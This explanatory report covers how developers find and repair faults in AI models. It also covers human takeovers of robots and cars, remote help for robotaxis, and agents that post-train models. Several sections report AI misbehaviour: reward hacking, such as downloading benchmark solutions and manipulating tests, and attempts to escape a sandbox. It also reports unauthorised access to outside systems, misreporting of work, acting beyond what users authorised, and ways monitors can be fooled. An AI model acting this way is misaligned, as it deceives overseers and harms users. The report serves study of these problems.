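Reward hacking learned in training can spread to other tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own practice environments that were open to cheating. In simulated tests on other tasks, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and was willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, it had not gone nearly as far. A normal training mix contains a much smaller share of faulty environments, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice. But both Anthropic and OpenAI have named their reinforcement learning environments as one source of their models' recent misbehaviour, according to Fortune (2026).

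### The repair cycle

Suppose a nurse suggests a dose that is too high and the assistant agrees with her. The repair has six steps:

| Step | What the agency does | Who or what usually does it today |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The nurse reports the reply | Users, testers, and programs that scan records of the model's behaviour |
| Reproduce | The team asks 50 similar questions and counts how often the model gives in | Models write the questions and judge the replies |
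| Find the cause | The team discovers that doctors often preferred agreeable replies in earlier comparisons | Mostly people, with models searching the data |
| Make a change | Nurses write examples of polite disagreement | People, or an AI agent if a test defines success |
| Retrain | The team runs another round of fine-tuning | Software |
| Check for side effects | The team tests whether the model now contradicts nurses who are right | Software runs the tests; people choose them and decide whether to release the model |

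Rare faults are hard to reproduce. If a model shows a fault once in 1,000 conversations, a team that asks it 50 questions has only about a 5% chance of seeing the fault. The team would need to ask about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance, which is why developers leave the job of reproducing faults to models.

Developers can correct unwanted behaviour by changing the data, the reward, the environment or the instructions. Changing the instructions is quickest because it needs no retraining, but it may not work as well. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) compared prompting and fine-tuning as fixes for a small open model that agreed with users too readily. The model still did so 35% of the time with 20 well-chosen examples added to its input, compared with 5.3% after fine-tuning.

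### A flattering version of ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

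The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weights of the reward signals can make training favour flattery, even if each reply's scores stay the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the reward and user ratings for the rest, the honest reply gets 0.76 and the flattering reply 0.63. If the main signal's share drops to 60%, the honest reply gets 0.64 and the flattering reply 0.72.

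Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations had shown no problem, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI decided to release the model because of the good test results, and later said this was the wrong decision.

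OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's written rules for its models had a whole section against it. But none of the tests that a new version had to pass before release measured sycophancy.

Many users soon reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

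Withdrawing the update solved the immediate problem without repairing the new model, and it also removed whatever the update had improved. The cause remained partly a guess. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account a few days later, OpenAI added the interaction between several changes as a cause, and called this an early assessment. Neither account describes retraining the model with one change left out, which would have been the most direct way to check.

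OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that behavioural problems could now block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before everyone else. These measures give human testers more influence over the decision to release a model.

### Loops and shortcuts in K2-Horizon

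The fault in the K2 Team's two small models, which got stuck in repetitive loops, was much easier to define. The team treated it with an extra preference-training stage that used Final Token Preference Optimization. As the name suggests, this method compares alternatives for a single token, so it can target the point where an answer goes wrong and leave the rest of the model's behaviour mostly unchanged. According to *K2-Horizon*, the stage removed almost all of the endless answers, and scores on standard benchmarks stayed flat. Performance on agent tasks improved most, because one endless answer can stall a whole task.

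The flagship model had a different kind of loop. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark in which an agent types commands into a live computer session, a slow command can leave the screen unchanged for a while. The model often reacted by repeatedly trying to interrupt or kill the program. The team counted a loop whenever five or more turns in a row contained an interrupt or kill command. At the end of mid-training, 12.9% of attempts at the benchmark's tasks contained a loop.

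Reinforcement learning reduced this only slightly, to 11.6%, but it nearly eliminated exact repetition within the loops. The share of turns inside loops that repeated the previous turn's commands exactly fell from 61.8% to 0.3%, so a monitor that searched for exact repetition would have wrongly shown the problem as solved.

The team found a likely cause in the training data. Part of the data for the last stage of mid-training showed agents working in a terminal, and they never waited in the 446 turns that followed unchanged output. In the terminal demonstrations for the final fine-tuning, agents waited in 70.1% of such turns, and after the first phase of that fine-tuning the loops appeared in less than 1% of attempts. Other models had written most of the demonstrations, so people contributed the diagnosis and the data pipeline. The demonstrations used the same agent software as the benchmark,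 so the improvement may be smaller in software the model hasn't seen.

That fine-tuning also fixed a side effect of reinforcement learning, which had raised the share of tasks the model solved from 37.8% to 46.1%. It had also raised the number of replies in a format that the agent software couldn't read, from 1.49 to 3.26 per attempt. After the final stage, the model produced 0.11 such replies per attempt and solved 70.2% of the tasks.

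The team then checked whether the model had really solved them. It had made eight attempts at each of 89 tasks, 712 in all, and 500 had passed the verifier. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the full record of each pass together with the task, a reference solution and the verifier's output. It flagged 24 of the 500 as reward hacking:

| What the agent did | Passes |
|---|---|
| Read the expected answer in the task's setup files | 8 |
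| Copied the fix from the public project on which the task was based | 5 |
| Used correct results left in the task's files to build or check its answer | 5 |
| Downloaded the benchmark's own solution | 4 |
| Manipulated the tests so that they passed | 2 |

If these count as failures, the score falls from 70.2% to 66.9% (476 of 712). The judge reviewed only the passes, so the audit can't show how often the model tried to cheat and failed. People would also need to check a sample of the verdicts to know how many cases the judge missed or flagged wrongly.

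Most of these cases require changes to the tasks. Cleaning up the files would deal with 13 of them, and cutting off internet access would deal with the nine that involved copying or downloading. But these changes only remove the opportunity, and a model that takes any available shortcut will do the same in the next carelessly set up environment.

### Agents that repair a named failure

AI models can now do much of the repair work themselves. Developers use automated audits to notice and reproduce faults. In Petri, an open-source tool from 2025, one model plays the users and tools in a simulated situation designed to provoke bad behaviour, and another grades the conversation. Bloom, a related framework, generates many test questions about a single behaviour.

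A3, the system from the comparison of instructions and fine-tuning, starts after an audit has found one example of a fault. It guesses what kinds of question trigger the fault and writes 20 harmful questions for each guess, along with 20 harmless ones that look similar. The harmless questions test whether the repaired model has become too cautious. A3 then fine-tunes the model in rounds, adjusting the settings and the mix of data after each one. Its targets were a failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than 1% on general benchmarks.

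A3's repair of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights was good but incomplete. The 5.3% failure rate came from A3's own test questions, which it had kept out of training. On an independent sycophancy benchmark, the model's failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests measure sycophancy differently, but the gap suggests that A3 defined the fault too narrowly.

The repair worked less well on a Llama model of similar size, which easily lost its general abilities during fine-tuning. A3 had to use 85% of the training data to preserve them, and the failure rate fell by only a little over 2%. When the researchers applied settings that had worked for Qwen, Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%.

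Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents more freedom. An alignment failure is behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended, and the study chose ten:

| Failure | Behaviour the agents tried to reduce |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees |
| Jailbreaks | Carrying out a harmful request disguised by a trick |
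| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Secretly acquiring advantages that the task doesn't need |
| Deception | Stating something false under pressure, despite knowing better |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group influence the text |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it doesn't belong |
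| Reward hacking | Satisfying a stand-in for the goal instead of the user's real aim |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing the answer |

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and tested it on a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU. It then saw the score, shared it with the others and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. A separate monitor read their code before each run, and a later review excluded the 2.4% of attempts that involved cheating.

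The score was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model improves from 0.40 to 0.85, the method has closed 75% of the gap to 1.00 (0.45 / 0.60). Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the results. Closing 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gives a geometric mean of zero, so the agents couldn't ignore a difficult test. Using several benchmarks was important because methods developed on only one did not generalise.

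Anthropic, where Chen and Kirchner did the work, reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For the study, 28 safety researchers also submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had two and a half years' experience on average, and each could work for up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human methods. The best methods for deception were much closer, with the agents' only 20% better than the human one.

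Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted an idea once and never saw its score, while the agents could improve theirs repeatedly. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. A fair comparison would give the researchers the same feedback and computing time.

Five agents running for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. This comparison leaves out the cost of the GPUs and of the people who chose and validated the benchmarks.

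The agents also depended on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique. In a single trial without the literature review, they closed 20.7% of the gap, compared with 29.4% with it. Starting from a researcher's idea didn't improve their results, but they had already read much of what researchers know.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours with only around 2,400 training examples, while the released version, after Anthropic's full training, reached 72%. The comparison favours Sonnet 5, because it had been optimising for Petri, the same test used to measure the result, and because the production training had to cover many behaviours besides these ten.

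### Looking for failures without a name

The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title is more accurate, because the agents need a benchmark to improve on, and a failure that nobody has described doesn't have one. Chen and colleagues list new and rare failures as a main limit of the method.

Automated audits can partly fill this gap. In March 2026, Anthropic published a method called abstractive red-teaming, which searches for categories of user question that reliably make a model act out of character. It can find situations that no tester has thought of. But a judge still needs some description of the intended character, so the search works best for finding new examples of a known kind of fault.

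Audits can miss serious faults in a model, as Anthropic found in 2026. During security tests, its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems on four occasions. The tests should have been closed off from the internet but weren't. Anthropic later concluded that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. It had seen milder forms of both faults before, but its audits before release had not shown that they could be this severe. It had never tested its models on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

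Once Anthropic knew what to look for, software could search on a scale that people couldn't. A program first scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known cases again and no others of similar severity. An earlier, smaller search had missed a whole set of records, including those of the fourth case.

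The same assessment found a weakness in using models as monitors. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the most serious case because that reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated. Adding more monitors of this type won't help much if they reach the same conclusion as the model. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught such behaviour reliably in tests.

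Anthropic searched the training of its models back to the Claude 4 series and found no single source of the biased reasoning. Adding more training environments designed to teach good behaviour still reduced the fault on a separate test. A developer can therefore sometimes repair a fault without knowing its cause, but it then has less reason to expect that the fault won't return.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider what happens if agents take over more of this research. If neither agents nor people find a solution, the developer at least knows that the model isn't safe. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about results that look convincing but contain errors nobody notices, since the developer would then release the model with confidence. Their argument applies most to tasks without a clear test of success, such as deciding whether the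 list of ten failures is complete. Most of what Chen and colleagues automated does have a clear test.

Chen and colleagues suggest three lines of research. One is a model that predicts the next generation's faults from earlier generations. Another is a way to estimate the probability of very rare faults accurately enough for agents to work on reducing it. The last is a program that turns a few examples of a new fault into a realistic test. This program seems closest to working, because A3 already expands one example into a large set of questions. A person or a monitor still has to recognise that first example as a fault. OpenAI's testers came close to doing this with GPT-4o when they felt that something was off.

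### Repairs that took weeks or fell short

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. The company went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits and changed the training environments. Loss spikes also lead to rollbacks, but a monitor that tracked only the loss would not have triggered this one.

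By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. Software reviewed every environment, but a person had to decide about each one it flagged, and the backlog was growing. In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software and the review process, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. Someone had to fix each of these before it could return.

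More human review wouldn't have solved everything. In some cases, the software correctly flagged a faulty environment, but reviewers dismissed the flag as a false alarm, so the model kept training in it. Anthropic is now making it harder to dismiss a flag.

After the incidents in its security tests, Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a program to detect escape attempts. If being caught lowers a model's reward, the model may learn to avoid detection instead of stopping the behaviour, so Anthropic adapted the program to reduce this incentive. At the end of August, most of the training had resumed, but some environments still awaited human review.

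OpenAI had a similar delay. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. OpenAI said a significant number of jobs would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure environments, with safety work going first. Much of this work was security engineering rather than repair of the models, but it is still part of correcting a model, because a developer can't safely retrain a model in an environment it might escape from.

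Even a long effort may not produce a model that the developer is willing to release. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without asking first.

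Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra was also less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The two changes may be connected, because a model that learns to keep going when it meets an obstacle may also do so when the obstacle is a missing permission. OpenAI hasn't said this happened, though Jain did speak of a trade-off in safety work. If the faults are linked, training against one could bring back the other, and the team would have to measure both after every change.

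Unlike with GPT-4o, OpenAI's tests found the problem before the public did, but they did not provide a remedy. OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

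## Robots and vehicles that learn from human takeovers

When a neural network is controlling a robot or a car, a person can take over in the middle of a task, and their actions show the network what it should have done. Takeovers are easy to count, so some of the clearest figures on how much human help a learning system needs come from robots and vehicles.

### Why copying a driver breaks down

Suppose the health agency buys a small electric cart to carry medicines between its buildings. One of the six people drives it by remote control for an hour while a program records the camera images and her steering. A network then learns to predict her steering from the images, much as a language model learns from written demonstrations. Engineers call this imitation learning and call the network that chooses the actions a policy.

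In the recordings, the driver keeps the cart in the middle of the path. When the policy drives and steers slightly wrong, the cart drifts towards the edge, where the camera shows a view that appears in none of the recordings. This makes the next prediction less reliable, and the cart drifts further. Recording another hour of good driving wouldn't help much, because it would mostly add views from the middle of the path.

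Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. Then its total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

T²ε

In a task of T steps, the policy has T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε, and one mistake can spoil up to T later steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, up to 10 steps can be spoiled on average. If the task is twice as long, that average can reach 40. This is a worst case, and a cart in a narrow corridor whose walls push it back to the middle would do much better.

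### Letting the learner drive

DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues proposed, collects examples from the situations the policy gets itself into:

1. The expert drives, and a first policy learns from her recordings.
2. The policy drives, and the expert supplies the action she would have taken in each situation it reaches.
3. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on everything, and goes back to step 2.

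The expert may also do part of the driving in the early rounds, so that a bad policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach.

With enough rounds and data, the extra cost is at most about

uTε

plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the learning policies reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the driver can always bring the cart back within three steps, u is about 3, and the 100-step example gives an extra cost of 0.3 for the same ε. Doubling the length only doubles it. But if one wrong turn sends the cart down a flight of stairs, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain imitation's. The proof also assumes a loss with a simple bowl shape, which deep networks don't have, so for modern robots the formula is a guide rather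 than a guarantee.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A policy trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't improve it. A policy trained with DAgger never fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each. Each lap gave about 1,000 examples at five steering updates per second, so the expert had to steer for only about 50 minutes in total.

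Step 2 is awkward for a person because she has to steer a cart that doesn't respond to her steering. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that this can be unsafe in a real vehicle, and that the apparent delay between her steering and the vehicle's movement probably makes her labels worse. In their version, the expert watches and takes full control whenever she thinks it necessary. This version did better than DAgger and plain imitation in both a simulated and a real driving task.

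An expert who decides when to take over has to watch the robot all the time. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) lets the robot decide instead. The robot asks for help when a situation looks unfamiliar or risky, within a set limit on human attention. This could let one person supervise several robots, as long as each robot detects when it needs help.

### Blocking a catastrophe before it happens

Reinforcement learning depends on trial and error, but some errors are unacceptable even once. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn three Atari games and block every action that would have caused a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle into a forbidden zone in Pong. The person substituted a safe action, and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions, called the Blocker, took over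 this role for the rest of the training.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. Penalizing forbidden actions without blocking them wasn't enough. In Pong, the agent trained this way kept forgetting what it had learned, and even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and 30%.

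The Blocker worked less well in the third game, Road Runner. The agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level, a form of reward hacking that the Blocker was supposed to prevent. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen to be killed, and the Blocker, which had been trained on few examples like this, failed to stop it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels and retrained it. This cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to a fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but it never reached zero.

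Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour with a simple formula:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophes to learn, so the person had to watch for about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. Teaching the same simple rule starting with such an agent would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching, or more than 330 eight-hour shifts. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent of that time might need 100 million frames to find all the ledges it could fall from, the estimate was at least a year.

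Today's agents learn from far fewer frames, so the figure for Montezuma's Revenge is out of date. But the relationship in the formula still holds, so the better the agent is, the longer a person has to watch to see one mistake. Saunders and colleagues suggested making agents look for catastrophes early, or calling the person only near danger or in unfamiliar situations. They warned that a program that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

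### Robots that practise with a person at the controls

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues combined takeovers with reinforcement learning on real robot arms. For each task, an operator first spent about five minutes producing examples of success and failure, and a classifier trained to tell them apart provided the reward. The operator then demonstrated the task 20 to 30 times. While the robot practiced, the operator watched and took over with a 3D mouse when it got stuck or was about to fail.

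The HIL-SERL system stores human actions separately and draws half of every training batch from them, so that a few corrections aren't lost among thousands of the robot's own attempts. The policy learns which actions lead to success rather than simply copying the human ones, and can end up faster than the operator.

This made a big difference. The baseline in the table is HG-DAgger, which learned by imitation from the same number of attempts and a comparable number of corrections:

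| Task | HIL-SERL training (hours) | Success with HG-DAgger | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip a cable into place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Mount part of a car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Hand an object from one arm to the other | 2.5 | 79% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% |

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each of these tasks, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Training all 12 skills in the study took about 24 hours. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the system never completed the dashboard task and inserted the memory card only 48% of the time.

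Luo and colleagues define the intervention rate as the share of time steps in an attempt during which the person is in control, averaged over 20 attempts. It fell to 0% by the end of training. The operator still had to watch even when not using the mouse, and some tasks also needed a person to put the parts back after each attempt. The rate therefore measures how much the robot's behaviour improved, but not how many hours of work the operator saved.

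Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, started with a much more capable policy. In *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), it used a vision-language-action model, which produces movements from camera images and a written instruction. The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots.

To improve the robot's model, the researchers trained a second network to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done. If the estimate falls from 100 steps to 70 after the robot has taken ten, those ten actions saved 20 steps. During training, good actions are labeled "positive" and the rest "negative", and the model learns from both. In use, the model is given the label "positive" and produces the kind of action that had that label in training. The researchers always labeled human corrections "positive".

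A robot learning to assemble cardboard boxes trained in two rounds, each with 600 attempts without help and 360 in which an operator intervened. If each of those 360 attempts had lasted ten minutes, the time limit used in testing, the operators would have spent 60 hours on them per round. The number of boxes finished per hour doubled, and the robot folded and labelled boxes within the limit about 90% of the time.

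Folding T-shirts and shorts needed no corrections. After one round of 300 attempts, the robot succeeded more than 90% of the time, and after two it was 50% faster than before. Takeovers seem to matter most when the starting policy is too weak to find a solution by itself, which would also explain why Luo and colleagues needed them. Amin and colleagues say that people still had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded, make corrections and reset the scene.

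### When the person gets it wrong

Marking every correction as positive assumes that people correct well. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts don't do it consistently well. This is harder still with humanoid robots, where *ROVE* (2026) reports that people's takeovers are often hesitant, inefficient or wrong. ROVE therefore estimates the value of each action and learns mainly from the good ones. RLIF instead penalizes whatever the robot did just before the takeover, regardless of how well the person steered.

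*BEE* (2026) looks at which parts of a correction people agree on. For example, operators helping a robot insert a plug may always move it to the same sideways position but lower it at very different speeds. BEE learns to predict both the correction and how consistent it is, then keeps the robot close to the human position and lets it find its own speed. It averaged 91.2%, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two competing methods, and had the lowest intervention rate on all three real-world tasks. The developers ran these tests themselves and didn't compare BEE with every other method from 2026.

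The preparation hasn't changed much since HIL-SERL. *ReF-HIL* (2026), tested on five tasks including precision assembly, still starts each task with 20 human demonstrations and keeps an operator at a 3D mouse. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a separate agent to decide when to interrupt the robot, what to do instead and when to hand back control, with a person available for emergencies. This agent has the same role as the Blocker but also steers the robot, and it carries the same risk that the robot fails in a way the agent doesn't recognise.

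### Advice for driverless cars

Remote workers who help driverless cars often don't drive them. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has remote agents its cars can contact about a blocked lane or an unexpected construction zone. According to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, wrote in February 2026 that these agents answer requests from the car's software, which can use or reject their advice.

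Remote advice is easily confused with remote driving. In *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines*, Sims first described the cars as switching control to remote drivers, but later corrected this because Waymo says its agents only supply information. The difference affects safety, since a driver on another continent would have to cope with delayed video, while a car that only receives advice keeps control of its steering and brakes. It also affects learning. When an operator takes over one of Luo's robots, her movements become training data, while an agent's advice changes no weights unless the company later trains on a record of it.

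Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for its fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. It had previously kept such numbers confidential, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*. The 70 include a team in the United States that deals with collisions and the police. Roughly half of the agents work in the Philippines, Waymo said in a letter to Senator Ed Markey. Keeping 70 agents on duty day and night takes about 290 people working 40 hours a week, so Waymo needs many more agents than the ratio suggests.

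The disclosure didn't include how often the cars ask for help. Even if it had, the rate would be hard to compare with another company's. Suppose that in 1,000 hours of driving, company A's cars make 100 requests for advice that take 20 seconds each, and company B's staff take over 10 times for five minutes each. Company A has ten times as many interventions but uses a third less human time. Company B may also count only the takeovers that prevented an accident. A rate per kilometre would favour whichever company drives more on motorways.

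The rate also depends on where a company expands. As Waymo's service spreads to more cities, its cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet figures, according to The Last Driver License Holder's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), so outsiders can't easily update the ratio from February.

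### How many systems one person can serve

If each system asks for help L times an hour and each request takes t hours, then

systems per person ≤ 1 / (L × t)

If a system asks for help once every two hours and each request takes three minutes, then L = 0.5 requests per hour and t = 0.05 hours, so one person can serve at most 40 such systems. Halving either the number of requests or the time each one takes doubles this limit. That time must include understanding the situation as well as answering.

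In practice, one person can supervise fewer systems because requests for help coincide. If requests arrive at random and their lengths vary around three minutes, a person responsible for 40 systems takes about 13 minutes on average to respond to each request. With 20 systems, the average wait is a little over two minutes, which may be fine for a robot folding laundry but not for a car blocking a junction.

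Large teams respond faster than one person, even when each member has the same amount of work. One person with 30 systems would keep them waiting for more than five minutes on average. If ten people shared 300 systems, the average wait would be less than half a minute, because all ten would rarely be busy at once. This advantage disappears when the requests have a common cause. If a flood closes several streets, dozens of cars may need help in the same minute.

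Seventy agents can give 3,000 cars at most 84 seconds of help per car per hour, or 168 seconds if only half the cars are on the road. The true figure must be lower, since agents can't be busy all the time. This fits Waymo's claim that its software does nearly all the work, but it doesn't show how often the cars need help. At 30 seconds per request, 84 seconds would be enough for almost three requests per car per hour.

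The formula applies only if the system can detect when it needs help and signal for it. Otherwise, someone has to watch it constantly, and one person can supervise only one system, however rarely it fails. In February 2026, Tesla's robotaxis still had a human monitor in every car, according to Sims.

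## AI agents that do the training engineer's work

Training engineers do most of their work at a keyboard, so an AI agent can attempt it too. Our six people at the health agency could give an agent a small pre-trained model, 300 test questions about medicines, one GPU and ten hours, and ask it to raise the model's score on the questions.

### From a request to a trained model

The agent reads the goal and the rules, tests the untrained model and writes a training program. It then launches the program, looks at the result, changes something and tries again. A language model chooses each step, and the software around it, called a scaffold, carries out the commands and returns their output.

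*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) includes the record of one such run. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had ten hours to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B, a model with four billion weights, to write short Python functions. Before this training, Gemma solved none of 20 trial problems. The agent searched the web for programming exercises and wrote a training program, including a filter to remove exercises that were also in the test. It then started a training run on 203,178 examples, which timed out after almost six hours with 38% of the steps done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, doubled the batch size and finished a second run. When the trained model wouldn't load, the agent found that a configuration file was missing and downloaded it. Gemma now solved 28.7% of 150 problems, and further training on 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The fees for using Claude came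 to $4.62.

The agent recovered well, but it had wasted more than half its time. The progress display implied that the first run would take about 15 hours, so an engineer who checked it early would probably have stopped the run within minutes.

To see how much of an engineer's job this covers, we can use the six kinds of work in Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026):

| Kind of work | What it includes | Who did it for Gemma |
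|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue | People chose the model, the test and the time limit |
| Design | Research ideas, engineering plans | The agent |
| Build | Code and datasets | The agent, using published data |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware | The agent, on a single GPU |
| Analyse | Results of experiments | The agent, with a test that people had chosen |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, decisions | Hardly anyone, since the agent only had to submit a model |

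Epoch AI divides these six into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. A 4 means the AI does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result, and a 5 means there is little or no human involvement. Epoch AI admits that its ratings are subjective, but the list helps show what a test leaves out. For example, "run" also includes keeping large clusters healthy and serving finished models to users, which an agent with one GPU doesn't do.

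### Ten hours on one GPU

The Gemma run was one of many in PostTrainBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can do post-training without human help. It pairs each of four small base models (1.7 to 4 billion weights) with each of seven tests. The tests cover school and competition mathematics, science, Python, creative writing, health advice and function calling (writing a correct command for another program). For each of the 28 pairs, the agent gets ten hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU. The agent can search the web and choose any data and method, but it must not train on the test questions or submit a different model.

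The overall score gives more weight to tests on which the developers' own post-training gained less:

weight ∝ 1 / (score of developers' tuned model − score of base model)

The developers' versions gained 83.5 points on function calling and 27.5 on competition mathematics, so a point in competition mathematics counts about three times as much. In March 2026, the overall scores were:

| What Rank and colleagues tested | Score |
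|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5% |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Developers' own tuned versions | 51.1% |

The best agent tripled the base models' score, but much of this improvement came from teaching them to answer in the right format. One base model scored 8.5% on the science questions, where random guessing would give 25%. Worked examples in the prompt raised the overall score to 18.1% without any training, and the agent's ten hours of work produced a score only about five points higher than that. About a third of the agent's gain came from function calling, where the score rose from 1.5% to 75.9%.

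Agents beat the developers' own versions in three cases. An agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. An agent trained SmolLM3 to score 91% on the same test, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version. The third win, 33% to 31% on science questions, is small enough to be chance. These comparisons favour the agents because the developers wanted a model that could also chat, reason and refuse dangerous requests. But the agency may not need all of those abilities, and a specialised model could suit it better.

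Nearly all the agents relied on training models to imitate worked examples. Only those based on Claude tried reinforcement learning, always after a round of imitation. Many agents stopped early, some after two or three hours. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often finished in under ten.

### When the agent cheats
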